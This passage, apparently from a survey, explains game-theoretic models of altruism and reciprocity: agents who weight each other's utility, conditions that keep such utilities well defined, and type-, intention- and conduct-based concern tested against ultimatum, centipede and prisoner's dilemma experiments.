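The numerator is the utility of a linear altruist with λ = a. As long as ab is below 1, the denominator is positive, so dividing by it scales the utility of every outcome by the same positive factor and doesn't change the agent's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma with a = b = 0.5, this factor is 4/3, which raises the utility of mutual cooperation from 4.5 to 6 and the utility of defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 5.33. The agent still cooperates whenever a exceeds 1/3.

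Agent 2's weight b has no effect on what agent 1 does. Srinivasan derives this result in *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and finds it hard to believe. A commenter replies that b affects how much utility agent 1 gets. With a = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to agent 1 if its partner also has a weight of 0.5, but only 4.5 if the partner is selfish and cooperates for some other reason. So b matters if agent 1 can choose its partner.

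Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, concludes instead that it takes less altruism to cooperate with an egoist than with another altruist. Jamison's prisoner's dilemma is the one used here with every payoff tripled and then lowered by 9, so the thresholds can be compared directly. But in Jamison's examples, an agent's weights on its own payoff and on the other's utility add up to 1. To cooperate, such an agent needs a weight of 1/4 on the utility of an egoist, but 2/5 on the utility of a partner who divides its weight equally between the two. Jamison's explanation is that defection hurts an altruist less because the altruist also values the defector's gain. But the altruist in the equations above values that gain too, and there the threshold is always 1/3. The result comes from the scaling, because a partner who divides its weight equally counts its own payoff at only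 half.

### When the weights are too large

The solution behaves very differently once ab reaches 1, as the prisoner's dilemma shows for agents with equal weights:

| Weights | Both cooperate | It defects on a cooperator | It cooperates with a defector | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 6 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 | cooperate |
| a = b = 0.9 | 30 | 21.05 | 18.95 | 10 | cooperate |
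| a = b = 1 | no solution | no solution | no solution | no solution | undefined |
| a = b = 2 | −3 | −1.33 | −2.67 | −1 | defect |

As ab approaches 1, the utilities grow without limit. At a = b = 1, the equations require x1 + x2 = 0, which no outcome in the game satisfies. At a = b = 2, the equations have a solution again, but it has the wrong sign. Two agents that each care twice as much about the other as about themselves would both defect and rank mutual defection above every other outcome.

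Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote David Pearce on why this solution is absurd. If x1 falls by 1, U1 should first fall by 1. That lowers U2 by 2, which lowers U1 by another 4, and both keep falling without end. But according to the formula, both utilities rise.

Jamison excludes such cases by defining utility as the end point of a process. Each agent starts from its material payoff, works out how satisfied the other is, revises its own satisfaction, and repeats. With weights of 0.5 and mutual cooperation, each agent's satisfaction goes 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63 and so on towards 6. With weights of 2 and payoffs of 1 each, it goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing, although the equations have the solution −1. Jamison calls a utility function synergistic if, among other conditions, the process always converges.

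With two agents, whether the weights cause difficulty depends on their product. A parent with a = 2 and a child with b = 0.25 cause no difficulty, and neither does an agent with a weight of 50 whose partner is selfish.

### More than two agents

In a group, an agent values another's payoff both directly and because third parties it cares about value that payoff too. Suppose each of seven agents puts a weight a on the utility of each of the other six. Solving the seven equations shows that each behaves like a linear altruist with λ = a / (1 − 5a), so a weight of 0.1 on utilities is equivalent to 0.2 on material payoffs. In the game Commons Harvest, a weight of 0.4 on every other agent's reward was enough for cooperation. A weight of about 0.13 on their utilities would have the same effect.

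An agent can even come to care about a stranger. In an example from *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023), agents 1 and 3 care about each other, while agent 2 cares about agent 1 and may not know that agent 3 exists. If all the weights are 0.5, agent 2's utility is x2 + 0.67x1 + 0.33x3. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that agent 2 really calculates this. In what they call an affective equilibrium, each agent only has to perceive correctly how satisfied the people it cares about are and choose its best action given those levels.

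The limit on a is also lower in larger groups. In the group of seven, it is 1/6. At a = 0.2, any two of the agents on their own would be well within the limit for a pair, since 0.2 × 0.2 is only 0.04. But if all seven earn 1, the equations give each a utility of −5.

Economists have proposed several conditions that rule out such results. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses one from the theory of matrices with a dominant diagonal, and extends the theory to an infinite sequence of generations that care about one another. The condition holds if one can choose units of utility for each agent so that the absolute values of each agent's weights on the others add up to less than 1. The parent and child above satisfy it, because measuring the parent's utility in units three times as large changes the weights from 2 and 0.25 to 2/3 and 3/4.

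Ray and Vohra require a condition they call coherence, which has two parts. For every combination of actions, the equations must have exactly one solution, and if the agents start from utilities of very large magnitude and recompute them, the largest magnitude must shrink. Both parts must also hold within every subgroup when everyone else's utilities are fixed. Uniqueness is a real restriction when utilities are not linear. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, so two people who love each other might be both happy or both unhappy in identical circumstances.

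Heifetz and colleagues use a weaker condition, non-reinforcing mutual affection. Under this condition, if all the agents' beliefs about each other's satisfaction shift at once, in any direction, at least one agent's recalculated satisfaction will change by less than the others now believe, so the new beliefs cannot all be correct.

| Condition | Two linear agents | a = 2, b = 0.25 | a = 2, b = −2 |
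|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (Ray and Vohra) | a and b both between −1 and 1 | fails | fails |
| Dominant diagonal (Bergstrom) | ab between −1 and 1 | holds | fails |
| Non-reinforcing affection (Heifetz and colleagues) | ab below 1 | holds | holds |

Heifetz and colleagues say that for two agents a dominant diagonal requires both weights to be between −1 and 1, but their definition allows the change of units, so only the product of the weights matters. The last column describes an agent that loves someone who hates it. The equations give it a sensible utility of (x1 + 2x2) / 5, but Jamison's process of repeated revision would swing ever more widely and never converge to that value.

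### Why well-behaved concern can still leave a dilemma

Ray and Vohra prove that when agents affect each other only through their satisfaction, coherence guarantees that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This holds whether the agents love or hate each other. Heifetz and colleagues prove a similar theorem for affective equilibria under their weaker condition, assuming that utilities vary smoothly.

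When agents love each other, everyone's utility rises with everyone's x. Each agent's action changes only its own x, so the action that is best for itself is also best for everyone. The case of hate is less obvious, and there the limits on the weights are essential. Ray and Vohra credit Bergstrom with an example of two feuding neighbours, Hatfield and McCoy, who enjoy whiskey and put a weight of −2 on each other's utility. Each man's utility then works out to −1/3 times his own whiskey plus 2/3 times the other's. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank a full measure.

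The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because there an agent's action changes its partner's material payoff directly. Two agents with a = b = 0.2 satisfy all three conditions, yet both defect and get a utility of 1.25 each, when mutual cooperation would give them 3.75 each. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite the game so that each agent's utility depends only on its own action and the other's utility. For instance, a cooperator would get 3 when its partner's utility is 3, and 0 when its partner's utility is 4. But every such rewriting either violates coherence or makes utility jump abruptly. The conditions ensure that the agents' utilities make sense, but the agents cooperate only if a exceeds 1/3.

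Efficiency can also fail when agents divide a fixed stock. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who share one good and cannot trade or make gifts. In their model, when one person holds 80% of the good and puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility, both would be happier if a little of it went to the other person, but neither can make that transfer.

### "I want whatever you want"

According to the LessWrong post, two people who adopt each other's preferences can end up in a familiar conversation where each asks what the other would like to do and answers that they want whatever the other wants. Srinivasan's remedy is for both to say first what they would prefer if they ignored each other's preferences. Suppose that, on this basis, one person values burgers at 6, Italian food at 5 and sandwiches at 1, while the other values them at 0, 3 and 4. With a = b = 0.5, and leaving out the common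 factor of 4/3, the first person's totals are 6, 6.5 and 3, and the second's are 3, 5.5 and 4.5, so both choose Italian.

Srinivasan suggests that the limit on ab captures the failure to decide, since two people who care too much about each other's wishes will never reach a decision. A commenter answers with an example in which the weights are 0.01 and 1,000. Both people favour the same option from the second step on, even though their total utilities grow without bound, so runaway utility and indecision are different problems.

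The equations in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) show where indecision comes from. They give each person a weight α on their own enjoyment and 1 − α on the other's utility. If α is zero for both, the equations reduce to U1 = U2 and U2 = U1, which any number solves, and how much each person enjoys the food no longer affects the result. Even a tiny α restores a definite answer. At α = 0.01, each person's utility is about 50.3% their own enjoyment and 49.7% the other's, so they agree on almost everything. Deference leads to deadlock only when it is total on both sides, or when people hide the preferences the other is trying to defer to.

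### Agents that act wholly for others

Agents can aim only to satisfy each other without their goals becoming circular if each has a fixed ranking of outcomes. Berge equilibrium describes such agents. It is a set of strategies in which the others could not give any agent a better outcome by changing their strategies, even jointly, while that agent's own stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always leaves the partner better off, so the only Berge equilibrium is mutual cooperation.

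Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, ask what happens when a planner, such as someone writing a constitution or chairing a committee, designs institutions for agents like these. The planner has a rule for which outcomes are best given everyone's preferences, but only the agents know those preferences. So the planner sets up a procedure in which each agent sends a message and the messages determine the outcome. The procedure succeeds if, whatever the agents' preferences, its equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that the rule selects.

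The main theorem applies when agents may rank the outcomes in any strict order. If a rule never selects an outcome when everyone prefers another, a procedure can achieve it in Berge equilibrium only if the rule is dictatorial, meaning it always selects one particular agent's favourite outcome. For self-interested agents, economists had proved the same impossibility only for groups of two. With three or more, Eric Maskin's "king-maker" procedure achieves a non-dictatorial rule that meets the same condition. Agent 1 names one of the others as king and the king picks an outcome, so the result can be the favourite of any agent except agent 1.

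An example shows why altruists cannot achieve the king-maker rule. Three agents rank outcomes A, B and C as follows, best first:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| C | B | C |
| B | C | A |

The rule selects A and B, the favourites of agents 2 and 3, so any successful procedure must have one equilibrium leading to A and another leading to B. Suppose agent 1 sends its message from the B equilibrium while agent 3 sends its message from the A equilibrium. In the B equilibrium, the others could not have given agent 1 anything better than B. Since B is agent 1's worst outcome, its message forces B whatever the others send. Similarly, agent 3's message forces A, its worst outcome. The procedure cannot produce both outcomes, so no such procedure exists.

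Savva and colleagues call this a paradox because the agents' devotion to one another solves the prisoner's dilemma but leaves a planner with fewer options. They also prove that self-interested agents can achieve every rule that these altruists can, and some others. With three or more self-interested agents, if all but one send the same message, the planner can treat the remaining agent as the deviator. Among altruists, several agents may have changed their messages together to help one of them, so the planner can't tell who deviated.

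Savva and colleagues conclude from this that strategic altruism has no value for institutional design, which is a strong reading of their result. The theorem requires a procedure to work for every possible set of preferences and to have no unwanted equilibria. They give an exception: altruists can achieve the set of stable matchings in a matching market where everyone's worst outcome is to stay single. Their agents also give no weight to their own payoffs when choosing what to do. For agents whose preferences include some concern for others, Savva and colleagues cite mostly positive results, such as Serkan Kucuksenel's 2012 finding that more altruism tends to bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level.

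### Breaking the circle

Richard Kennaway, commenting on *Taking into account another’s preferences*, suggests handling circular utilities by stopping the recursion after one reflection, so that U1 = (1 + ab)x1 + ax2. This utility is always finite, but using it can change what the agents do. With a = b = 0.35, they would cooperate under the full solution, but stopping early lowers the effective concern weight to 0.35/1.12, or about 0.31, and they defect. With a = b = 3, the weight is 0.3, so two extremely devoted agents also defect. Stopping one term earlier or later would restore the original weight. Kennaway sees no principled way to choose where to stop.

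Another fix is to limit the weights. Jamison keeps them between −1 and 1 in the linear case with two agents, and Simon and colleagues make each agent's weights add up to 1. Jamison's limit excludes the parent with a weight of 2, even though that parent's utility causes no problem when the child's weight is small. In larger groups, the limits must be tighter. Making the weights add up to 1 avoids these reversals, but then how much concern an agent needs depends on its partner's weight, as in Jamison's prisoner's dilemma.

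Some commenters would instead cap the utility an agent can draw from others. A cap keeps utilities from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee a single solution, and once an agent reaches the cap, its concern for others stops influencing its choices. If two agents with a = b = 0.5 can each draw at most 1 from the other's utility, an agent gets 4 from mutual cooperation and 4.5 from defecting on a cooperator, so both defect.

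The simplest fix is for agents to count only material payoffs, which turns them back into linear altruists. David Bell and Ralph Keeney, whose 2009 argument Simon and colleagues discuss, favour this because otherwise an agent's enjoyment counts twice, once directly and once through the pleasure it gives the other agent. For two agents with ab below 1, the fix doesn't change their choices within a game, and it makes weights of any size safe. One commenter objects that happiness is greater when people share it. The fixed model does lose that effect, so an agent no longer has a reason to prefer a partner who cares about it over a selfish one who behaves the same way.

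The case for this repair is stronger for artificial agents. Another commenter points out that people probably don't care about each other's utility functions as such, but programs could, and then a real explosion is possible. The drawback of the repair is that concern no longer passes through third parties unless the designer builds it into the weights. If seven agents put a weight of 0.1 on each other's utility in the original equations, the designer has to put a weight of 0.2 on each other agent's material payoff to get the same behaviour, and raise it to 0.25 if an eighth agent joins.

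## Concern that depends on the other's character or conduct

A linear altruist above the threshold cooperates with a defector as readily as with a cooperator, even if its concern is based on the partner's utility instead of its payoff. An agent with conditional preferences varies the weight it puts on the partner's welfare. In some models the weight depends on what kind of agent the partner is, which the agent has to infer from behaviour. In others it depends on what the partner intended, so the agent also has to know what the partner expected to happen. In others it depends only on what the partner did, so the agent only has to see the move.

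### The partner's type

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives every player a coefficient a between −1 and 1. It is positive for altruists, zero for selfish players and negative for spiteful ones. The concern weight that player i puts on player j's material payoff is

(a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ)

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the partner's coefficient matters, not the concern weight itself. Each player has a fixed weight at λ = 0, as in linear altruism, while the partner's coefficient counts as much as the player's own at λ = 1.

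In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile if the concern weight exceeds 1/3. With λ = 1, two agents with a = 0.5 give each other a weight of 0.5 and cooperate. If one of them meets a selfish agent with a = 0, both weights are 0.25, so both agents defect and earn 1. A linear altruist would have cooperated with the selfish agent and earned 0. At λ = 1, any two agents give each other the same weight because each averages the same two values of a, so neither can exploit the other if they know each other's types.

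This protection can fail at lower values of λ. With λ = 0.45, the value Levine uses for people, an agent with a = 0.5 gives a selfish partner a weight of 0.34, which is just enough for the agent to cooperate. The selfish partner gives the agent a weight of 0.16, so the partner defects and gets 4.

Protection also depends on whether agents can see their partner's type. Suppose λ is 1 again, half of agents have a = 0.5 and half have a = 0, and nobody can tell them apart. An altruist's expected weight on a stranger is 0.375, so it cooperates with everyone and averages 1.5, while selfish agents average 2.5. If fewer than a third of agents are altruists, the expected weight falls below the 1/3 needed for cooperation, and altruists defect even on each other.

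### Types that refer to each other

Levine's coefficient is a number that the modeller assigns to each agent. Defining an agent's character instead by how it treats agents of various characters risks being circular. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer address this in *Interdependent Preference Models as a Theory of Intentions* (2016) by describing types in stages. The first stage lists all the preferences an agent might have, depending on whom it meets. The second describes how its preferences vary with the partner's first-stage description, the third how they vary with the partner's second-stage description, and so on. No stage refers to itself, and two agents whose descriptions match at every stage have the same personality.

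With λ = 1 and only the coefficients 0.5 and 0, Levine's types differ at the first stage. The altruist's possible weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the selfish agent's are 0.25 and 0. An agent that favours the kind-hearted can therefore, in principle, identify them from preferences alone. This doesn't work for an agent that favours its own kind. If red and blue agents each give a weight of 0.5 to their own colour and 0 to the other, both types have the possible weights 0.5 and 0 at the first stage, and no later stage separates them. The model therefore has to include colour as an observable characteristic, separate from personality.

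Gul and Pesendorfer also use their framework to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity. The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma where the second mover sees the first mover's choice before replying. A selfish first mover who expects an altruist to reciprocate cooperation will also cooperate. If every first mover cooperates, the second mover learns nothing about the first mover's type from the move. With λ = 1, a second mover with a = 0.5 will then reciprocate only if it already thought the first mover was more than 1/3 likely to be an altruist.

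### What Levine estimated

Levine fitted the model to an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. A proposer demanded part of $10, and a responder either accepted the rest or left both with nothing. Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when players had experience, and grouped the demands into three levels. Assuming that more altruistic players demand less, each level corresponds to one type:

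| Demand | Share of proposers | Responders who accepted | Type | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $5 | 28% | 100% | altruistic | 0.29 |
| about $6 | 52% | 82% | normal | −0.22 |
| about $7 or more | 20% | 65% | spiteful | −0.90 |

A fixed weight for each type cannot explain these figures. The 65% who accepted $3 must include some but not all of the normal players, so a normal player must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If the weight a is fixed, this requires 3 + 7a = 0, or a = −3/7. After allowing for rejections, a proposer with that weight would value demanding $7 at $3.71 and demanding $6 at $3.43. The fixed-weight model therefore predicts that normal players would demand $7, but they demanded $6.

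Letting the weight depend on the proposer's type removes the contradiction. A responder can infer from a demand of $7 that the proposer is spiteful. With λ = 0.45, a normal responder gives such a proposer a weight of −0.43, compared with −0.22 for another normal player. Normal players can therefore be harsh towards a greedy proposer without being greedy themselves. Any λ between 0.22 and 0.58 fits the data, and Levine picks the values in the table "somewhat arbitrarily" from the middle of the range.

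Levine could infer little from the ultimatum data about how altruistic the altruists are, so he used the last move of a centipede game run by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. In this game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player can take 80% of a pot and leave 20% for the other, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the last move, the second player could take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass, keep $1.60 and give the other $6.40. About 18% of those who got that far passed. If altruists are indifferent between the two choices, the weight they put on another altruist's payoff is 1.60/5.60, or about 0.29.

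That left no free parameters to fit the earlier moves, so those moves test the model. Selfish players who expect each other to be selfish should take the money at once, but almost nobody did. Enough players passed at the end that even a selfish player did better by staying in. Levine measured how much players lost by their choices under the utility function each theory assigns them. The average loss per game was about 1.5 cents under the altruism model and 14.5 cents under the selfish one.

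The same estimates did reasonably well in a public goods experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker, where players could put tokens into a common pool. With four players and a return of 0.3 to each player per token, a contributor would need a coefficient above 1, which the model rules out, and nobody contributed. At a return of 0.75, contributions were 29% of the maximum with four players and 24% with ten, close to the 28% of players whom Levine classes as altruists. The model predicts that the larger group would contribute at least as much, and Levine attributes the reversal to the small sample. It also predicts that each player gives everything or nothing, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens. This is a weaker test than the centipede game because the players met the same partners repeatedly.

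In a market where nine buyers bid for one object worth $10, the price rose to $9.95 or $10, as predicted for selfish buyers. Levine shows why altruism and spite need not change this result. If one buyer bids low, the object still sells to another buyer, so the group's total gain is the same and each buyer might as well bid for itself. Selfish-looking behaviour in a competitive market is therefore poor evidence that the traders are selfish.

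Levine's model fails in other experiments. In dictator games, one player decides how much to give another, and people often give something. The model predicts that no player with a coefficient below 1 will give, since each dollar given costs the giver a dollar. In a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, players could harm each other but rarely did. Levine suggests that spite may partly be direct retaliation for bad treatment, and not only a response to the other player's character.

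### Are most people spiteful?

Levine estimates that 72% of players have negative coefficients. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that such people would commit massive vandalism, since the police cannot watch everyone. He says 72% of players would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would give up more than 95 cents. Those figures are too high if the stranger is of average type, in which case Levine's formula gives about 22 cents for a normal player and 69 cents for a spiteful one. But it would still be odd for the typical person to pay 22 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar.

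Experiments support the objection. Levine proposed testing the model with a game in which an unprovoked player can make another lose money at little cost. The model predicts that at least 20% of players would do so. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin ran a similar test, in which players could either take 20 and give another person 80, or leave both with nothing. Rotemberg reports that almost all chose the 80–20 split. In another of Charness and Rabin's games, 73% gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400, which even the altruists in Levine's model would not do for a stranger.

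The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini raises the same difficulty. In the version with the highest reward for mutual cooperation, 60% cooperated, and cooperating there requires a concern weight of 0.2. Under Levine's estimates, even an altruist places a weight of only about 0.13 on a stranger of average type, so nobody should have cooperated.

Rotemberg's alternative keeps the idea that people judge each other's altruism but drops the linear formula. People start out mildly altruistic towards everyone and expect a minimum level of altruism from others. As long as the other's behaviour is consistent with that minimum, the concern weight stays at its normal positive value. If the behaviour proves that the other falls short, the person becomes angry and the weight drops directly to −1.

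Giving the benefit of the doubt can excuse a defection. If a linear altruist defects in the prisoner's dilemma without expecting any reply, its weight on its partner's payoff was at most 1/3. A partner that requires a weight of at least 0.2 has no grounds for anger, because an agent with a weight of 0.3 would also have defected. If the partner requires at least 0.4, it does have grounds for anger, and will now accept a loss of up to 1 to take 1 from the defector.

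A low offer in the ultimatum game depends only on how the proposer values the other player's money, so it reveals much more about the person making it than a high price or an aggressive bid in a market does. Those prices and bids have other explanations, so they provoke less anger. This lets Rotemberg explain why people reject low offers without assuming that they wish strangers ill.

The explanation has problems of its own. If proposers maximise their average earnings and everyone's minimum is at least zero, more than half of responders must accept an offer of nothing. In studies that Rotemberg cites, only 33% or even 15% do. To match these results, Rotemberg assumes that proposers enjoy small gambles, although experiments on risk find both a taste for gambles and an aversion to them. He also chooses a drop to −1 partly because it ensures that even angry responders accept an equal split.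 Still, it is easier to believe that people have a moderate taste for gambling in the laboratory than that seven in ten enjoy harming strangers.

### Intentions and beliefs

The same action can be kind or unkind depending on what the person taking it expected it to do. Ordinary game theory can't represent this because payoffs depend only on what the players do. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs may also depend on the players' beliefs, including those about each other's beliefs. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) uses this framework to model people who help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind.

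The model needs a measure of kindness. Rabin's basic idea, as *Modelling Kindness* (2018) sets it out, is

kindness = what the choice gives the other − the average of the most and the least it could have given

In the prisoner's dilemma, if an agent expects its partner to cooperate, it can give the partner 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The average is 1.5, so the kindness of cooperating is 1.5 and that of defecting is −1.5. If it expects the partner to defect, it can give 4 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The average is then 2.5, so the two kindness values are the same.

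Rabin divides kindness by the range of possible payoffs, here 3, which makes it 0.5 or −0.5, and then uses

utility = own payoff + perceived kindness of the other × (1 + own kindness)

An agent that believes its partner is kindly cooperating gets 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 from cooperating and 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25 from defecting, so it defects. Material payoffs scale with the stakes but kindness measured this way does not, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the stakes are less than half as large. Rabin considers it a strength of the model that fairness matters less when acting on it means giving up more. He suggests that people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar, but few would reject $1 million out of $10 million.

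Rabin's theory leaves out the order of moves. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extend it to games in which players see earlier moves and revise their view of each other's kindness as they go. Their utility, for two players, is

own payoff + Y × own kindness × perceived kindness of the other

where Y measures how much the player cares about reciprocity, and kindness is no longer divided by the range. Since a player's own kindness rises one for one with what it gives the other, the concern weight is simply Y times the other's perceived kindness. With Y = 1/3, the weight in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma is 0.5 on a partner expected to cooperate and −0.5 on one expected to defect. The conditional agent in the first comparison of static, conditional and dynamic preferences had exactly these weights.

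When one agent moves first, the kindness of its action depends on how it expected the second mover to respond. Suppose it expected the second mover to answer defection with defection, and to answer cooperation with cooperation with probability p. Cooperating then gives the second mover 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p on average, and defecting gives it 1. The kindness of cooperating is half the difference, (3 − p)/2. This is 1 if the first mover was sure the second would cooperate and 1.5 if it was sure the second would defect, so cooperating is less kind when the first mover expects cooperation in return.

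This can rule out any equilibrium in which the second mover always repays cooperation or never does. With Y = 0.25, the second mover's weight is 0.375 if it thinks the first mover expected nothing back, so it cooperates. If it thinks the first mover counted on repayment, the weight is only 0.25, so it defects. Both responses contradict the expectations that produced them. In the only equilibrium, the second mover repays cooperation one time in three, which gives a kindness of 4/3 and a weight of exactly 1/3. With Y above 1/3, the second mover always repays.

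To apply this theory, an agent has to estimate what its partner expected the agent to do. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested the theory by asking people for these beliefs and recording their choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. About 80% of first movers made the choice that was best for their own earnings, best according to the reciprocity theory, or both. This test is lenient because a purely selfish choice also counts as a success. The other 20% were nearly always kinder than the theory predicts. The later version of the study, *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games*, reports that second movers, who had an actual move to respond to, chose in line with the theory in both games.

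### Conduct itself

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, show that reciprocity doesn't require beliefs about beliefs. They assume that a player has preferences over its own strategies, and that these may depend on the strategy the other player is using. If the preferences satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, only one more assumption is needed. Between two strategies that leave the other equally well off, the player prefers the one that pays it more. It follows that the player acts as if maximising

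own payoff + w × the other's payoff

where w may be different for each strategy of the other player, and may be negative.

This result gives the formula a foundation but doesn't yet make w a measure of reciprocity. To do that, Segal and Sobel assume that each player can rank the other's strategies by how nice they are, and add a condition called reciprocal altruism. If a player is indifferent between two outcomes when the other player is behaving badly, and the other player then switches to a nicer strategy that leaves both outcomes available, the first player must now prefer the outcome that gives the other player more. Together with some technical conditions, this makes w rise exactly when the other player's strategy becomes nicer.

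One way to rank a partner's strategies is by the most each allows the player to earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator allows 4 and a defector 1. In Segal and Sobel's numerical example, w would be 1 towards a sure cooperator and about −0.9 towards a sure defector. For a partner who randomises, w falls between these values, and the player cooperates if the partner cooperates with a probability of at least 86%.

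Conduct-based weights can produce choices that no fixed ranking of outcomes could. In Segal and Sobel's example, one person brings beef or pheasant to a dinner and the other brings red or white wine. The first prefers pheasant, while the second prefers red wine with beef and hates white wine with it. If the second brings red wine, which the first likes, the first may return the favour by bringing beef. If the second brings white, the first may bring beef as a punishment. But if the second tosses a coin to choose the wine, the first may feel neither grateful nor vengeful and bring pheasant. In standard game theory, a choice that is strictly best against each wine is also best against any mixture of the two.

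Because Segal and Sobel leave the size of w open, their theory doesn't explain why people so often choose equal splits. It is also hard to apply to larger groups, where a player must decide how to treat someone who was kind to one person and mean to another.

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, make conduct-based concern specific enough to estimate. Their second mover has an emotional state θ, which in the simplest version is its concern weight. θ depends on relative status and on how the most the second mover can secure for itself after the first mover's choice compares with a neutral benchmark. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover can secure 4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. If the benchmark is 2.5 and a difference of 3 shifts θ by 1, then θ is 0.5 after cooperation and −0.5 after defection. These are the same weights as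 the conditional agent's, but here they don't depend on what the first mover expected.

Cox and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on two firms by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann. The first firm chose its output, and the second saw it and chose its own. If the first firm produced 12, the second could earn 36 by producing 6, which left the first with 72. If the second produced 7 instead, it would earn 35 and the first would earn 60, so it could punish the first firm by giving up only 1. The second firm produced more than was best for its own profit in 125 of 220 cases, and less in only 21. The excess tended to grow with the first firm's output, as we would expect if greed provokes anger.

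Inequality aversion cannot explain all of this. When the first firm produced 8, the second could match it and both would earn 64, yet 11 of 38 second firms produced more than 8. The estimated benchmark was an output of about 5.7, which suggests that second firms considered even an equal share of the market unkind. But the data can't distinguish a demanding benchmark from general ill will towards competitors. In dictator games, where there is no first move to provoke anyone, the same method gave an average θ of 0.42 when both people had the same amount. That supports Rotemberg's view that people are mildly altruistic until someone annoys them.

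### The same offer with different alternatives

The experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that showed how much the offers a proposer passes up matter tests these models well. Proposers divided 10 units, and in each of four games they could offer the responder either 2 or one alternative amount. All 45 responders stated in each game whether they would accept the 2. The kindness formula applies directly if the proposer expects the responder to accept. A prediction from Levine's estimates requires the further assumption that the proposers who offered 2 were the least altruistic.

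| Alternative offer | Proposers who offered 2 | Responders who rejected 2 | Kindness of offering 2 | Rejections implied by Levine's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 (9%) | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | no choice | 8 of 45 (18%) | 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 14 of 45 | 20 of 45 (44%) | −1.5 | 72% |
| 8 | 33 of 45 | 12 of 45 (27%) | −3 | 72% |

Fixed concern and inequality aversion both imply the same rejection rate in all four games. The kindness formula orders three of the games correctly but misplaces the last. It rates refusing to offer 8 as the unkindest act, but responders minded this less than refusing to offer 5, presumably because they didn't think a proposer was obliged to settle for 2.

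Levine's approach offers a reason why responders might reject an offer of 2 out of 10 more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split. Most proposers would keep 8 if the alternative was to keep 2, so doing so reveals little about their character. Keeping 8 when an equal split was available reveals more. With Levine's estimates, a normal responder rejects an offer of 2 if the weight it places on the proposer's payoff is below −0.25. The weight is −0.36 when the alternative was to offer 5, and −0.28, just below the threshold, when the alternative was to offer 8. The estimates predict rejections very well when the proposer had no choice, but they predict far too many when the proposer had one, which is another sign that they overstate spite.

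Cox and colleagues estimate a separate benchmark for each game, which lets their model accommodate the differences, but predicting behaviour in a fifth game requires knowing its benchmark in advance. In another experiment that they cite, Sally Blount found that responders accepted low offers more often if a computer had generated them at random. Any model in which character or intention matters can explain this, because a random offer is evidence of neither.

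### Expectations that confirm themselves

Two linear altruists with a weight of 0.5 have only one equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Two conditional agents with weights of 0.5 for cooperators and −0.5 for defectors have two equilibria in which neither randomises. Both cooperate if they expect cooperation, and both defect if they expect defection. Such an agent gains only 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator but loses 2.5 by cooperating with a defector, so it cooperates only if it is at least 83% confident that the other will too. This caution protects it from exploitation, but it also means that two agents willing to cooperate can stay hostile because each correctly predicts the other's hostility.

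Rabin finds the same pattern where the players' interests largely coincide. In his version of the choice between the fight and the opera, the payoffs of 2 and 1 for going together become 2X and X. Suppose each person goes to their own favourite and expects the other to do the same. Each then concludes that the other is giving up a pleasant evening to spite them. By Rabin's formula, each person's kindness is −1, sticking with their favourite is worth 0, and giving in is worth X − 1, so neither gives in as long as X is below 1.

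Relabelling the payoffs cannot reproduce this, because the same person strictly prefers to join the other in the friendly equilibrium and strictly prefers not to in the hostile one, even though the other goes to the same event in both. Rabin also proves that every game has at least one equilibrium in which no player feels kindly treated, so no game can be designed to guarantee goodwill among players with these preferences.

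Multiple equilibria make the models harder to test. With Levine's estimates, the ultimatum game also has an equilibrium in which everyone demands $7 and another in which everyone demands $8. Rotemberg's model has many equilibria too, and he focuses on those in which proposers make every possible offer up to an equal split. Cox and colleagues complain that models with beliefs about intentions typically have too many equilibria to be usable in most applications. Their model avoids the problem by describing only how a second mover responds to a move it has seen.

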